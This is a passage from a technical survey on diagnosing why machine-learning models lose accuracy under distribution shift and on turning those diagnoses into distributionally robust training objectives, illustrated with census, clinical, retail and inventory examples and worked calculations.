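The paper tests these recommendations on US census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In the first case, the researchers deliberately left education out of the inputs, trained the model on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Marylanders are more educated on average, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of employment in the two states.

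DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to P(Y|X), with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two terms for changes in the inputs. When the researchers added education as a feature and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The diagnosis did not identify education as the missing feature, so an analyst would have had to guess it from knowledge of the labor market.

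In two further cases, the researchers skewed the age distribution of the training data. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost about 17 points in the general population. DISDE attributed nearly all of this loss to the third term, and new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Another model was trained on data that included older people but too many young ones. DISDE's three terms for this model were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

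This last result shows a problem with matching remedies to terms. The third term was the largest, which called for collecting new data, yet reweighting worked well. Reweighting was chosen because the first term was larger than in the extreme case. The paper also cautions that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so separating input changes from changes in P(Y|X) is more reliable than the three-way split. The census cases compare each chosen remedy only with the old model, not with the other remedies, so they do not show how much a wrong diagnosis would have hurt performance.

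The satellite case uses DISDE to examine a failed remedy, Domain Adversarial Neural Networks (DANN). A neural network classified land use from images, with source images taken before 2013 and target images from 2016 onward. DANN uses unlabeled target images to learn internal features whose distribution looks the same in source and target, but it performed no better on the target than ordinary training (ERM).

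Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to each network's internal features, φ(X), instead of the raw images:

| Source of the accuracy loss, in percentage points | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Features, source to shared | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Relation of label to features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Features, shared to target | 4.6 | 1.5 |

DANN made the features look alike across the two periods, as intended, but the same features then indicated different land uses in each period. Someone who diagnosed "input shift" on the ERM network would have recommended a method like DANN, which moved the performance drop into another term without reducing it much.

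The disease example from the previous section also shows that DISDE's result depends on the variables chosen for the comparison. The model's error rate is 20% both before and after the label shift, so there is no drop to explain. DISDE applied to the inputs nevertheless gives a P(Y|X) term of about +7 points and an input term of about −7. The method can also be applied to the outcome Y, in which case every term is zero. An analyst who suspects a label shift should therefore run both versions.

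DISDE needs target labels and overlapping inputs, but no causal graph. S does not exist without overlap, and if there is little overlap, the middle term describes only a small and perhaps unusual part of the population. DISDE compares only two distributions at a time and works only for measures that average a loss over cases, which excludes the F1 score and the loss of the worst-off group. The benchmark WhyShift later used DISDE to classify shifts between real tabular datasets.

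Simpler decompositions do not use the shared distribution. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a two-term split, in which the inputs change first and P(Y|X) changes second. That split requires the source loss R_P(x) for every target input, so it would be undefined for the patients over 75. The paper's contribution is SHIFT, a method that goes beyond the average by testing whether either change has caused a large loss in some subgroup. It then tests which variables explain that loss. A domain expert must first choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth finding.

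*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) uses a residual method to explain why credit scores have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It tests whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether a covariate shift does, and attributes the remainder to degradation of the model itself. The remainder is an unreliable sign of concept shift because it would also include data faults and errors in the earlier steps.

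### Swapping mechanisms in a causal graph

A causal graph allows a finer division than inputs against P(Y|X). In the graph, the parents of a variable are the variables with arrows pointing to it. The joint distribution is then a product of causal mechanisms, one for each variable given its parents. If age affects blood pressure and both affect mortality, the three mechanisms are P(age), P(pressure | age) and P(death | age, pressure). An analyst can replace any set T of source mechanisms with their target versions and leave the others alone:

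$$P_T(x)=\prod_{j\in T}Q(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)\prod_{j\notin T}P(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$$

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) explained changes in data by swapping mechanisms in *Why did the distribution change?* They measured change in the whole joint distribution by the KL divergence, which splits exactly into one term per mechanism. A change in one variable, such as a retailer's average stock level, has no such split because the effect of replacing one mechanism depends on which others the analyst has already replaced.

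Their solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the mechanisms. If V(T) is the change in the quantity of interest after replacing the set T, the share of mechanism d is its average effect over all n! orders of replacement:

$$\phi_d=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[V(B\cup\{d\})-V(B)\Big]$$

B is the set of mechanisms that come before d in the order. The shares always add up to the total change, and a mechanism that has no effect in any order gets a share of zero.

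*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to a model's performance, so V(T) is the change in the model's average loss when only the mechanisms in T change. Nobody has data from such partial shifts, so the method simulates them by importance weighting. It weights each source case by the product of the target-to-source probability ratios for the mechanisms in T, and estimates these ratios with domain classifiers.

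### A calculation with two mechanisms

A special case of a linear example in Zhang and colleagues shows how the two kinds of attribution differ. In the source, an input X has mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = X plus random noise with variance 1. The model predicts Y = X, which is the best possible rule. In the target, the mean of X is 2 and the outcome is Y = 2X plus the same noise. The model's expected squared error is 1 plus the average squared gap between its prediction and the true line:

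| Mechanisms replaced by their target versions | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| P(X) only | 1 |
| P(Y given X) only | 2 |
| Both | 6 |

If P(X) changes first, it adds 0 and P(Y|X) then adds 5. If P(Y|X) changes first, it adds 1 and P(X) then adds 4. The Shapley values are the averages:

$$\phi_{X}=\tfrac12(0+4)=2,\qquad \phi_{Y\mid X}=\tfrac12(5+1)=3$$

The method attributes 40% of the performance drop to the input shift, although that shift alone would have done no harm. The shift contributes by moving cases to larger values of X, where the model's outdated slope causes larger errors.

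The KL method of Budhathoki and colleagues assigns 2 to P(X) and 2.5 to P(Y|X) in this example. These values depend only on the data, so they would be the same for any model. A second model that predicts Y = 2X from the start has a squared error of 2 in the source and 1 in the target. For this model, Zhang and colleagues' method assigns +2 to P(X) and −3 to P(Y|X), which shows that the change in P(Y|X) reduced the model's error. KL terms cannot show such a reduction because they are never negative.

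Shapley values also do not measure how much error a repair would remove. In the first version of the example, retraining the model to predict Y = 2X would remove all 5 points of added error, and restoring the old inputs would remove 4. These reductions add up to 9, more than the total increase, because either repair eliminates the interaction between the shifts. No method whose shares must sum to 5 can give both reductions correctly. An engineer choosing a repair should compare the error with and without it, and use the Shapley shares only to decide where to look.

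### How accurate causal attributions are

Budhathoki and colleagues tested their estimates on simulated data with known answers, where the outcome was formed by adding up to four independent inputs. With 500 cases per sample and a linear model of each mechanism, the errors in the estimated shares added up to 0.29 on average for shifts of 1 to 5 units. Boosted decision trees, which don't assume linearity, gave much larger errors that grew with the size of the shift.

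Two samples from the same distribution differ slightly by chance, so an unchanged mechanism can receive a share of the performance drop. To prevent this, the method first tests whether each variable still depends on the time period once its parents are known. If a variable doesn't, the method sets the share for its mechanism to zero.

The researchers applied the method to 30,718 real US census records from 1994 to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. They used their own knowledge to set the direction of the graph's arrows, which run from education to occupation and from both to income. The method attributed almost the whole gap to differences in occupation between men and women with the same education. The correct answer is unknown, so this case shows only that the method can give a plausible one.

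In one test, Zhang and colleagues generated artificial photographs of faces, changed between one and six mechanisms, and checked whether the largest attributions went to the ones they had changed. On average, 72% to 100% did, depending on the number of changes. Some of the changes hardly affected the model, so 100% was not the right standard.

Another test used handwritten digits whose color was linked to the label in the source data. When that link changed, the method attributed an ERM model's entire performance drop to P(color | label). A model trained with group DRO lost almost no accuracy to that mechanism, but it still lost a lot when the researchers changed how the digit's shape related to the label. The attribution thus correctly distinguished a shift that the robust training protected against from one that it did not.

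The clinical case comes closest to covering every step from diagnosis to remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict death in intensive care on patients from the US Midwest and tested it on 250 records from the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data to create an age shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, to age.

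Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the performance gap by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the southern records alone or on both regions together. The researchers knew about the age shift in advance and already had data on the missing patients, so the test is stronger evidence for the logic of targeted retraining than for the method's ability to discover unknown causes.

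Poor accuracy in small samples is a serious weakness. In a simulation where the true attribution to P(Y|X) was 0.169, Zhang and colleagues' usual estimator had a mean squared error of 0.031 at 1,000 cases. This is a typical error of about 0.18, about as large as the attribution itself. At 50,000 cases the typical error was about 0.04.

The method also assumes that the analyst has observed every variable in the graph, including the outcome, in both source and target. Each target mechanism must produce only values that the source mechanism could also produce, because otherwise the weights become infinite. DISDE is less strict on this point because it puts inputs without a match in a separate term.

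A wrong causal graph can make the attribution wrong even with unlimited data. When only P(Y|X) had changed and the researchers reversed the arrow between X and Y, the method divided the performance drop between P(Y) and P(X|Y). The shares still added up to the correct total, so nothing in the output revealed the mistake.

### Amazon's critique of Shapley attributions

Some of the researchers who developed the 2021 method have since criticized it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's attempts to explain changes in business figures such as revenue. They call the Shapley method "effectively a black box" because each share comes from fitted models and numerical procedures that managers cannot easily check. The shares typically do not add up exactly to the observed change, since each fitted model leaves some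 random error.

They also found that it was slow and needed a lot of data. On a graph with 34 variables and a year of daily figures, one set of estimates took minutes, and confidence intervals took more than ten minutes. Comparing months, each with about 30 days of data, often gave unstable results. A manager also cannot tell from a single share for "conversion rate changed" which group of customers changed.

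Zhou and colleagues' main theoretical objection to Shapley values is that they average over orders of change that the causal graph rules out. Suppose a shop cuts a price from $10 to $8 while buying habits also change. Sales rise from 100 units to 150, and revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,200. Under the old habits, the shop would have sold 120 units at $8. Under the new habits, it would have sold 130 at $10. Zhou and colleagues let the price change first, because price affects sales, and so attribute −$40 to the price and +$240 to the change in habits. Shapley averaging gives −$70 and +$270, because it also considers the order in which habits change first.

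In the simulations, the two methods agreed when only the price changed, and the ordered method was closer to the true contributions when both price and customers' habits changed. But the true contributions were defined as the ordered ones, so the simulations confirm that the methods estimate different quantities without settling which quantity is right. The graph shows that price affects sales, but not that prices changed before habits did. If customers' habits changed in March and the shop cut its price in April, the changes happened in the order that the ordered method excludes.

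The practical criticisms are harder to answer. Amazon's replacement starts from accounting identities, such as revenue equals units times price, and adds causal arrows only where the evidence for them is strong. It covers more than 130 business figures and runs in 1.6 seconds. No accounting identity links a model's error to most of its causes, so this approach may not be as fast or transparent for failing models.

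### Testing which distribution changed

DetectShift, Maia Polo and colleagues' method from the previous section, estimates how much each part of the distribution has changed. It trains domain classifiers on part of the data and computes the KL divergences on the rest. To test P(X), it repeatedly shuffles the source and target tags among the held-out cases and counts how often the shuffled data give a divergence at least as large as the unshuffled data. To test P(X|Y), it shuffles tags only among cases with the same outcome.

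The pattern of test results can identify the type of shift. In experiments on image and product-review datasets, label shifts were created by changing how often each class occurred. Once the shift was large enough, the tests detected changes in P(Y), P(X), P(Y|X) and the joint distribution, but not in P(X|Y).

In another experiment, DetectShift guided the choice of remedy. The source data were handwritten digits from one collection, and up to half of the target data came from another. The tests found a change in P(X) but no clear change in P(Y|X), so the researchers applied importance weighting, which improved the classifier's predictions on the target. Each comparison held back only about 310 images for testing, so the failure to detect a change is weak evidence that P(Y|X) was stable, although the improvement from importance weighting supports that conclusion.

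DetectShift requires no graph, but without target labels it can test only P(X) for shift. It also assumes that every kind of case in the target occurs in the source. Otherwise, the true KL divergence may be infinite even if the classifiers give a finite estimate. DetectShift measures changes in the data rather than in the model's performance, so a shift with a large divergence may have little effect on the model.

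Labels can take months to arrive, which delays this kind of diagnosis. Maia Polo and colleagues also studied credit records from Brazil, where the outcome was a late debt payment within the next three months. From February 2020, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a growing share of the total shift. They suggest that lenders' relief measures during the pandemic caused this. A lender would have had to wait until May to run this diagnosis for February.

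### Finding the affected columns

A data fault often affects only a few columns. DataFix (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*) finds those columns without outcome labels or a causal graph. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to distinguish a trusted reference dataset from the new one. If the forest succeeds, DataFix removes the columns that helped it most and trains another. It repeats this until the forest can no longer distinguish the datasets, no further column qualifies for removal, or half the columns are gone. A final step reviews the removals and reverses any that were unnecessary.

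A second procedure replaces the values in the suspect columns. It first estimates replacements from the other columns in several simple ways and keeps the version of the dataset that looks most like the reference data. If a classifier can still tell the new dataset from the reference data, the procedure tries other values for the most suspicious records, taken mostly from the reference data, and keeps those that make each record look most like that data.

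The researchers tested DataFix on datasets with between 8 and 198,473 columns, after corrupting 5%, 10% or 25% of the columns in ten different ways. It located the corrupted columns more accurately than eight other methods for all but one kind of corruption. Shuffling a column's values between records left its distribution unchanged, so methods that examine one column at a time failed, but DataFix could detect the broken relations between columns.

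DataFix assumes that the reference data are clean, that fewer than half the columns are corrupted and that the remaining columns have not changed. The last assumption fails whenever real changes, as well as corruption, affect the data. In the music-streaming example from the first section, DataFix would flag the activity column whether users were listening less or the database had failed. If users really are listening less, the correction would replace true values with ones that resemble the past and hide a change that the model needs to account for.

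The main evaluation of the corrections also measured how closely the repaired dataset resembled the reference, not whether each record regained its original value. As in the example of the altered coin, a repair can restore the overall frequencies and still leave individual records wrong. Staff should therefore use DataFix to decide which columns to inspect, and check the pipeline before they accept new values.

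Finding the features behind a concept shift requires a different method, because a feature can keep its distribution while its relation to the outcome changes. SGShift, the method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025), gives each feature a coefficient for the change in its relation to the outcome. It assumes the shift is sparse, meaning most of these coefficients are zero. One version, SGShift-K, adds knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that serve as controls. If a real feature appears no more important than its copy, the evidence that its relation has changed is weak.

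In simulations with 500 features, the competing methods' performance collapsed, but SGShift's did not. When the signal was much weaker relative to the noise, basic SGShift still ranked shifted features above unshifted ones more than 90% of the time. SGShift-K lost more accuracy but stayed ahead of the competing methods. The rankings also remained useful when many features had shifted, which violates the sparsity assumption. An engineer can then use the ranking to set priorities, but should not assume that the top few features are the only ones that shifted.

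SGShift needs outcome labels from the target. When labels are missing, *ShapShift* (2026) can still explain a change in the model's average prediction. It uses Shapley values to divide that change among changes in subgroup probabilities, such as the share of older patients who arrive as emergencies. This can explain why a hospital's average risk score has risen, but it can't show whether the higher scores are wrong.

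## How a diagnosis enters the robust training objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) protects a model only against the distributions in its ambiguity set. A diagnosis can determine which parts of the distribution may move within that set, in what direction, and how far. Suppose an attribution method traces a performance drop to a change in the inputs, and recent records show that patients are about six years older on average than those in the training data. Engineers could then build a set that keeps P(Y|X) fixed, contains only older populations, and limits the rise in average age to ten years. Without a diagnosis, they usually choose a distance and include every distribution within that distance of the training distribution.

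### A ball around the whole distribution

A divergence ball lets inputs and outcomes change in any way, as long as the total change is small. With the KL divergence as the distance, the set is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{joint}}=\{R:\ \mathrm{KL}(R_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_{X,Y})\le\varepsilon\}$$

An engineer can adjust only the ball's radius ε. In the earlier disease example, the label shift has a divergence of 0.37, and the original rule is wrong for 20% of patients both before and after the shift. A ball must have a radius of at least 0.37 to contain the shifted distribution, but a ball that large also contains distributions in which the rule is wrong for 59% of patients. If the set contains only label shifts, the rule's worst error rate is 20%, whatever the disease rate.

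The radius is also hard to estimate from unlabeled data, because it reflects only the part of the divergence that comes from P(X), which is 0.12 in the disease example. A radius of 0.12 would include the target distribution under covariate shift but exclude it under label shift.

A KL ball contains only distributions that make existing training cases more or less common, so it cannot represent new cases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Distributions in a Wasserstein ball can include inputs absent from training, which suits a shift that brings new kinds of cases.

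For classification, a divergence ball may not change the model at all. *Factored DRO*, by Mu, Chandak and colleagues, summarizes a proof by Hu and colleagues (2018) that DRO returns the same classifier as ordinary training (ERM) when inputs are continuous and the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The worst distribution in the ball makes every misclassified case more common by the same factor, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it. With a radius of 0.1, a classifier with 10% errors has a worst case of about 26%, and one with 20% errors has a worst case of about 40%.

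### Fixing the relation between inputs and outcomes

If a diagnosis points to a covariate shift, engineers can let P(X) move and keep P(Y|X) fixed. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, call this marginal DRO. Their set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α₀ of the training population:

$$\mathcal{U}_{X}=\{R_X:\ P_X=\alpha R_X+(1-\alpha)S_X \text{ for some } \alpha\ge\alpha_0 \text{ and some } S_X\}$$

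Here S_X is the input distribution of everyone else. With α₀ = 0.2, no kind of input can become more than five times as common as in training. The training objective has an equivalent form that does not require a search over distributions:

$$\min_f\sup_{R_X\in\mathcal{U}_X}\mathbb{E}_{X\sim R_X}\big[\bar\ell(X)\big]=\min_{f,\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\bar\ell(X)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad \bar\ell(X)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\mid X\big]$$

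The function ℓ̄(X) is the model's expected loss for cases with inputs X, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The best η is a cut-off between the inputs with the highest expected loss and the rest. If α₀ is 0.2, the expression equals the average loss over the 20% of the population with the highest expected loss.

Joint DRO uses the same formula with the loss of each individual case in place of ℓ̄(X), which makes it sensitive to noise. Suppose that 80% of patients have unpredictable outcomes, so that any model has a loss of 0 on half of them and 1 on the other half. The other 20% have predictable outcomes, but the current model has a loss of 0.7 on each. The worst 20% of individual cases all come from the first group and have a loss of 1, so the joint DRO objective would not improve even if a better model cut the second group's loss to zero. Marginal DRO compares the expected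 losses, which are 0.5 for the first group and 0.7 for the second, and so concentrates on the second group.

A simulation by Duchi and colleagues shows the same effect. They fitted a line through the origin to data in which 85% of points had positive inputs and noisy outcomes, while the other 15% had negative inputs and no noise. The outcome rose with distance from zero on both sides, so no line could fit both groups well. ERM fitted the majority and had a large error on the minority. Joint DRO concentrated on the noisiest points in the majority. Only marginal DRO fitted both groups acceptably.

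Estimating ℓ̄(X) is difficult in practice. If several people label the same image, their answers show how much of the loss is noise. But a patient has only one outcome, so Duchi and colleagues instead assume that the expected loss changes smoothly between similar inputs. Under this assumption, the guarantee weakens as the number of input variables grows, although their experiments suggest that it is pessimistic.

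A diagnosis can narrow the set further by identifying which inputs shifted. To protect only against changes in X₁, such as location, an engineer replaces X with X₁ in the formulas and treats all other inputs as part of the outcome. The set then contains populations with different mixes of locations, but everything else keeps the same distribution within each location. If a new scanner has also changed the images at one location, the target lies outside the set.

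### Separate limits for inputs and outcomes

Some diagnoses find that both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed, but by different amounts. Mu and colleagues give each its own radius. They study policies that observe a context X, choose an action A and receive a reward Z. For example, a campaign may observe a voter's household, choose one of several letters and record whether the person votes. Their objective is

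$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{R_X:\,\mathrm{KL}(R_X\|P_X)\le\delta_x}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim R_X,\,A\sim\pi}\Big[\inf_{R_Z:\,\mathrm{KL}(R_Z\|P_{Z\mid X,A})\le\delta_z}\mathbb{E}_{R_Z}[Z]\Big]$$

The inner search lowers the expected reward of each action in each context, and the outer search then shifts the population toward contexts where the policy does badly. If census data show that households have changed a lot, but letters work about as well as before in a small trial, the campaign can choose a large δ_x and a small δ_z. With δ_z = 0.1, a 50% response rate falls to 28% in the worst case.

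The extra radius does not always change the decision. If rewards are yes or no and every action has the same δ_z, the action with the highest original response rate in a context also has the highest worst-case rate there. So the Factored-DRO policy can differ from the ordinary one only when it cannot choose the best action for each context separately, for instance because it is a simple rule that must treat many households alike. The method is designed for policies with this limitation. An engineer could choose a different radius for each action, which would help if a diagnosis showed that only one kind of letter had lost its effect. However, this requires many more settings.

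*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate limits in a prediction problem. A US online retailer trained a model to identify customers who would not return within a year. Its discounts had never exceeded 20%, but between the training period and deployment it launched a "buy one, get two free" offer. The new customers had visibly different inputs. The relationship between receiving large discounts by email and leaving also reversed, from positive to negative.

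After finding both kinds of shift, the researchers used the set

$$\mathcal{U}=\{R:\ C_{\text{cov}}(P,R)\le\rho_1,\ C_{\text{conc}}(P,R)\le\rho_2\}$$

C_cov measures how far the inputs have moved in the model's internal features while the outcomes stay the same. C_conc uses the loss of a second model trained on a different part of the past data, so the concept shifts in the set resemble differences that already existed between parts of that data. Training against this set raised the average AUROC after deployment from 0.659 to 0.689.

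The diagnosis determined which parts of the distribution could change, but not by how much. The researchers chose the strength of both limits by training on some past periods and testing on another. None of those periods contained an offer like the new one, so this procedure could not show how large a change to expect. They also diagnosed the concept shift using later outcome labels, which the retailer would have had to wait up to a year to get.

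### Groups and how to find them

Group DRO suits a diagnosis that the shares of known groups have changed. If P_g is the training distribution within group g, its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the m groups:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{group}}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_gP_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_g=1\Big\}$$

The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so group DRO minimizes that group's loss. The usual algorithm keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by an exponential of the group's current loss and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.6, one weight update with a step size of 1 changes them to 0.38 and 0.62. The algorithm then updates the model with the new weights and repeats both steps.

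This set includes populations that consist entirely of one small group, which may be unrealistic. Jo and colleagues describe a more general set that limits changes in the shares and also permits changes within each group:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}\beta_gR_g:\ d_1(\beta,\alpha)\le\rho,\ \ d_2(R_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\ \text{for every } g\Big\}$$

Here α lists the training shares, and d₁ and d₂ are distances. If a diagnosis shows that the shares are stable but one group now looks different, an engineer can choose a small ρ and a large radius ε_g for that group. In their experiments, Jo and colleagues put no limit on the shares because they had no reliable information about them. They made ε_g inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size because a small sample represents its group less reliably.

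Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, but engineers may know only that the model fails on some cases. Error analysis can supply candidate groups. Some of the methods that Jo and colleagues review treat training cases with a high loss as members of an underrepresented group. Others cluster the model's internal features, or compare the training data with a carefully chosen reference dataset. After deployment, the SHIFT method from the previous section could also supply candidate groups, because it searches for subgroups in which a shift has caused a large loss. Engineers would then label the same subgroups in the training data and run group DRO with those labels.

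A group found from a model's errors may reflect mistakes in the data rather than a real population. For example, Waterbirds, a common test dataset for group DRO, labels three landbird species as waterbirds. A method that gives more weight to high-loss cases could teach a model to reproduce these wrong labels, so engineers should inspect a sample from each discovered group before training on it. If a group is absent from the training data, engineers need to collect new data for it, because no mixture of the existing groups contains it.

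Group DRO also needs strong regularization when the model is a large neural network. Suppose a network memorizes all 1,000 cases in a training set, including 20 from group B. The training loss is then about zero in every group, even if the network is wrong about 40% of new cases from group B. The training losses can no longer be used to identify the worst-off group, and any set of weights gives the same result as ERM. Regularization limits memorization, for example by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. The loss on the 20 training cases then better predicts the loss on new cases from that group, so the group weights can affect the model. Importance weighting has the same weakness, because a loss of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

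### Shifts in a known direction

Balls and group mixtures do not describe a change such as "doctors now order more tests for healthy patients." Parametric robustness sets do. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, consider a model that predicts disease (Y) from a patient's age (A), whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test (O) and the result. The order is itself a sign of disease, so a new testing policy can harm the model. They write the new probability of an order as

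$$R_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)=\sigma\big(\eta(A,Y)+\delta_0(1-Y)+\delta_1Y\big),\qquad \delta=(\delta_0,\delta_1)\in\Delta$$

The function η gives the original log-odds that a doctor orders the test, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The parameter δ₀ shifts these log-odds for healthy patients, and δ₁ shifts them for sick ones. All other parts of the causal process stay fixed. If doctors used to test 20% of healthy patients, δ₀ = 0.5 raises this to 29%. The set Δ contains the permitted values of δ₀ and δ₁. An engineer who knows that testing has increased can exclude negative values and use order records to help set an upper limit.

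These limits matter because, without them, the worst case is an absurd policy in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues show that an uncertainty set based on the 20% of patients for whom the model performs worst can produce the same scenario. A model that ignores tests would be unaffected by any change in testing policy, but it would lose useful information if the policy changed only slightly.

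Reweighting the training cases gives the expected loss for any given δ. If δ₀ = 0.5, for example, a healthy patient with a test gets a weight of 0.29/0.20, or about 1.5. Finding the worst δ is harder because the loss can have several peaks, so Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation that works for small shifts. Their method evaluates a fixed model rather than training a new one, but engineers can use it to compare candidate models by their worst loss over Δ. Choosing the candidate with the lowest worst loss is a limited form of DRO.

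### An example with a right and a wrong diagnosis

The following example compares ERM, reweighting and group DRO on a problem small enough to solve by hand. A model predicts the same constant for everyone, and its loss is the squared error. The mean outcome is 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and both groups have the same variance. Group B makes up 10% of the training data and 30% of the target population.

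If B's share is b, the best prediction is the overall mean, which also equals b. Predicting c gives the loss

$$L(c,b)=(c-b)^2+b(1-b)+\text{noise}$$

The first term is the excess risk, the part that a better prediction would remove. ERM predicts the training mean, 0.1, and exact reweighting predicts 0.3. DRO predicts the constant with the lowest worst-case loss over a range of shares. For predictions below 0.5, the loss is highest at the largest share in the range, so DRO over shares of 20% to 40% predicts 0.4, and DRO over all shares predicts 0.5.

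Now suppose the diagnosis was wrong. B's share stayed at 10%, but its mean fell from 1 to −1, so the target mean is −0.1. This is a concept shift within group B.

| Training method | Prediction | Excess risk if B's share rose to 30% | Excess risk if B's mean fell to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Exact reweighting to 30% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| DRO, shares of 20% to 40% | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
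| DRO, all shares | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

When the diagnosis is right, DRO over the narrow range of shares removes three quarters of ERM's excess risk, while DRO over all shares removes none. When the diagnosis is wrong, both versions of DRO do worse than ERM, and DRO over all shares does worst. Widening the range cannot correct a mistake about which part of the distribution moved, because it only adds mixtures of the old groups. Those mixtures all have means between 0 and 1, whereas the new mean is −0.1.

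The table also implies that, if these are the only two possibilities, reweighting has a lower expected excess risk than ERM only when the diagnosis is more than 75% likely to be right. For DRO over the narrow range, the threshold is 87.5%. DRO over all shares can at best match ERM.

Differences in noise can make DRO perform worse than ERM even when the diagnosis is right. Suppose the variance within group A exceeds that within group B by 1. For any positive prediction, group A then has the higher loss, although no model can reduce its noise. DRO over all shares therefore predicts 0 and ignores group B. When group B's share is 30%, DRO's excess risk is 0.09, more than twice that of ERM.

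### The cost of a wrong radius

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives an upper bound on a DRO model's excess risk in the target for a Wasserstein ball of radius r:

$$\text{excess risk}\ \le\ L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(Q,\,\mathcal{U}_r)+\Lambda_r+\text{terms that do not depend on } r$$

L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance in the data, and dist(Q, 𝒰_r) is the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the ball. This distance shrinks as the radius grows and reaches zero once the ball contains the target. The penalty Λ_r is the largest possible increase in the best source model's loss within the ball, so it grows with the radius.

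DRO improves on ERM's bound only if the penalty grows more slowly than L times the radius, which does not happen in the paper's simplest example. There, all source data have the value 1 and all target data have the value a. The two terms in DRO's bound sum to the larger of the shift's size, |a − 1|, and the radius, r. ERM's corresponding term is |a − 1|, so a positive radius never lowers the bound, and it raises the bound once r exceeds |a − 1|. For any radius below 1, DRO also makes the same decision as ERM.

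A simulation in the same paper shows that the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. A shop with limited space stocks two products, and running out of the second is more expensive. The simulation raised average demand by a distance of 16 and tested DRO with radii from one third to four times that distance. DRO responds to a larger radius by stocking more of the second product. This helped when demand for that product rose, even if the radius was far too small. When demand rose mainly for the first product, DRO performed about as well as ERM at a small radius and increasingly badly as the radius grew. The simulation let only average demand change, because an unrestricted Wasserstein ball would have led to the same decision as ERM.

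A second simulation modeled ten stores that could order stock early or pay more for emergency deliveries. Demand rose in a known direction by a distance of 4. When early stock cost 5 per unit and emergency stock cost 30, DRO with an overstated radius cost substantially more than ERM. DRO had already eliminated nearly all the emergency orders, so a larger radius only added unused stock. This disadvantage shrank as early stock became more expensive.

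DRO's ball used the estimated size of the shift but not its direction. The paper compares DRO with robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable loss and looks for the decision whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the distribution moves away from the source. The researchers set the acceptable loss from a forecast that included the shift's direction. Robust satisficing had a lower loss than DRO when they badly underestimated the size of the shift, and a higher loss when they knew its size but not its direction.

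### Why the kind of shift matters more as the shift grows

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) analyzes a case in which a decision-maker can bet that an unknown cost will be positive, bet that it will be negative, or not bet. The decision-maker sees a signal that differs from the cost only by random noise, and bets only if the result would be favorable with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The signal's average then rises by s, while the relation between signal and cost stays the same.

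An analyst who knows that this is a covariate shift can keep using the old relation between signal and cost. Strong signals become more common as s grows, so decisions become easier. If the signal and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the decision-maker declines to bet 60% of the time before the shift and only 12% of the time when s is 2. A worst-case ball just large enough to contain the same target also includes changes in the relation between signal and cost, even though that relation did not change. A decision-maker who must allow for those changes declines to bet more than 95% of the time.

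The benefit depends on whether the diagnosis is correct. An analyst who assumes a covariate shift will make overconfident decisions if the relation between signal and cost has also changed.

### Shifts in directions that the training data never showed

An engineer may know which inputs have moved without knowing how the outcome responds to them. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for linear models with hidden factors that affect both inputs and outcome. Suppose a model is trained on data from hospitals whose patients differ in age but receive similar drug doses. Comparing the hospitals shows how the outcome responds to shifts in age but not to shifts in dose. Several possible relations between inputs and outcome fit the data equally well, and they imply different losses after a change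 in doses. The robust risk, which is the worst loss over the ambiguity set, is therefore only partly identifiable.

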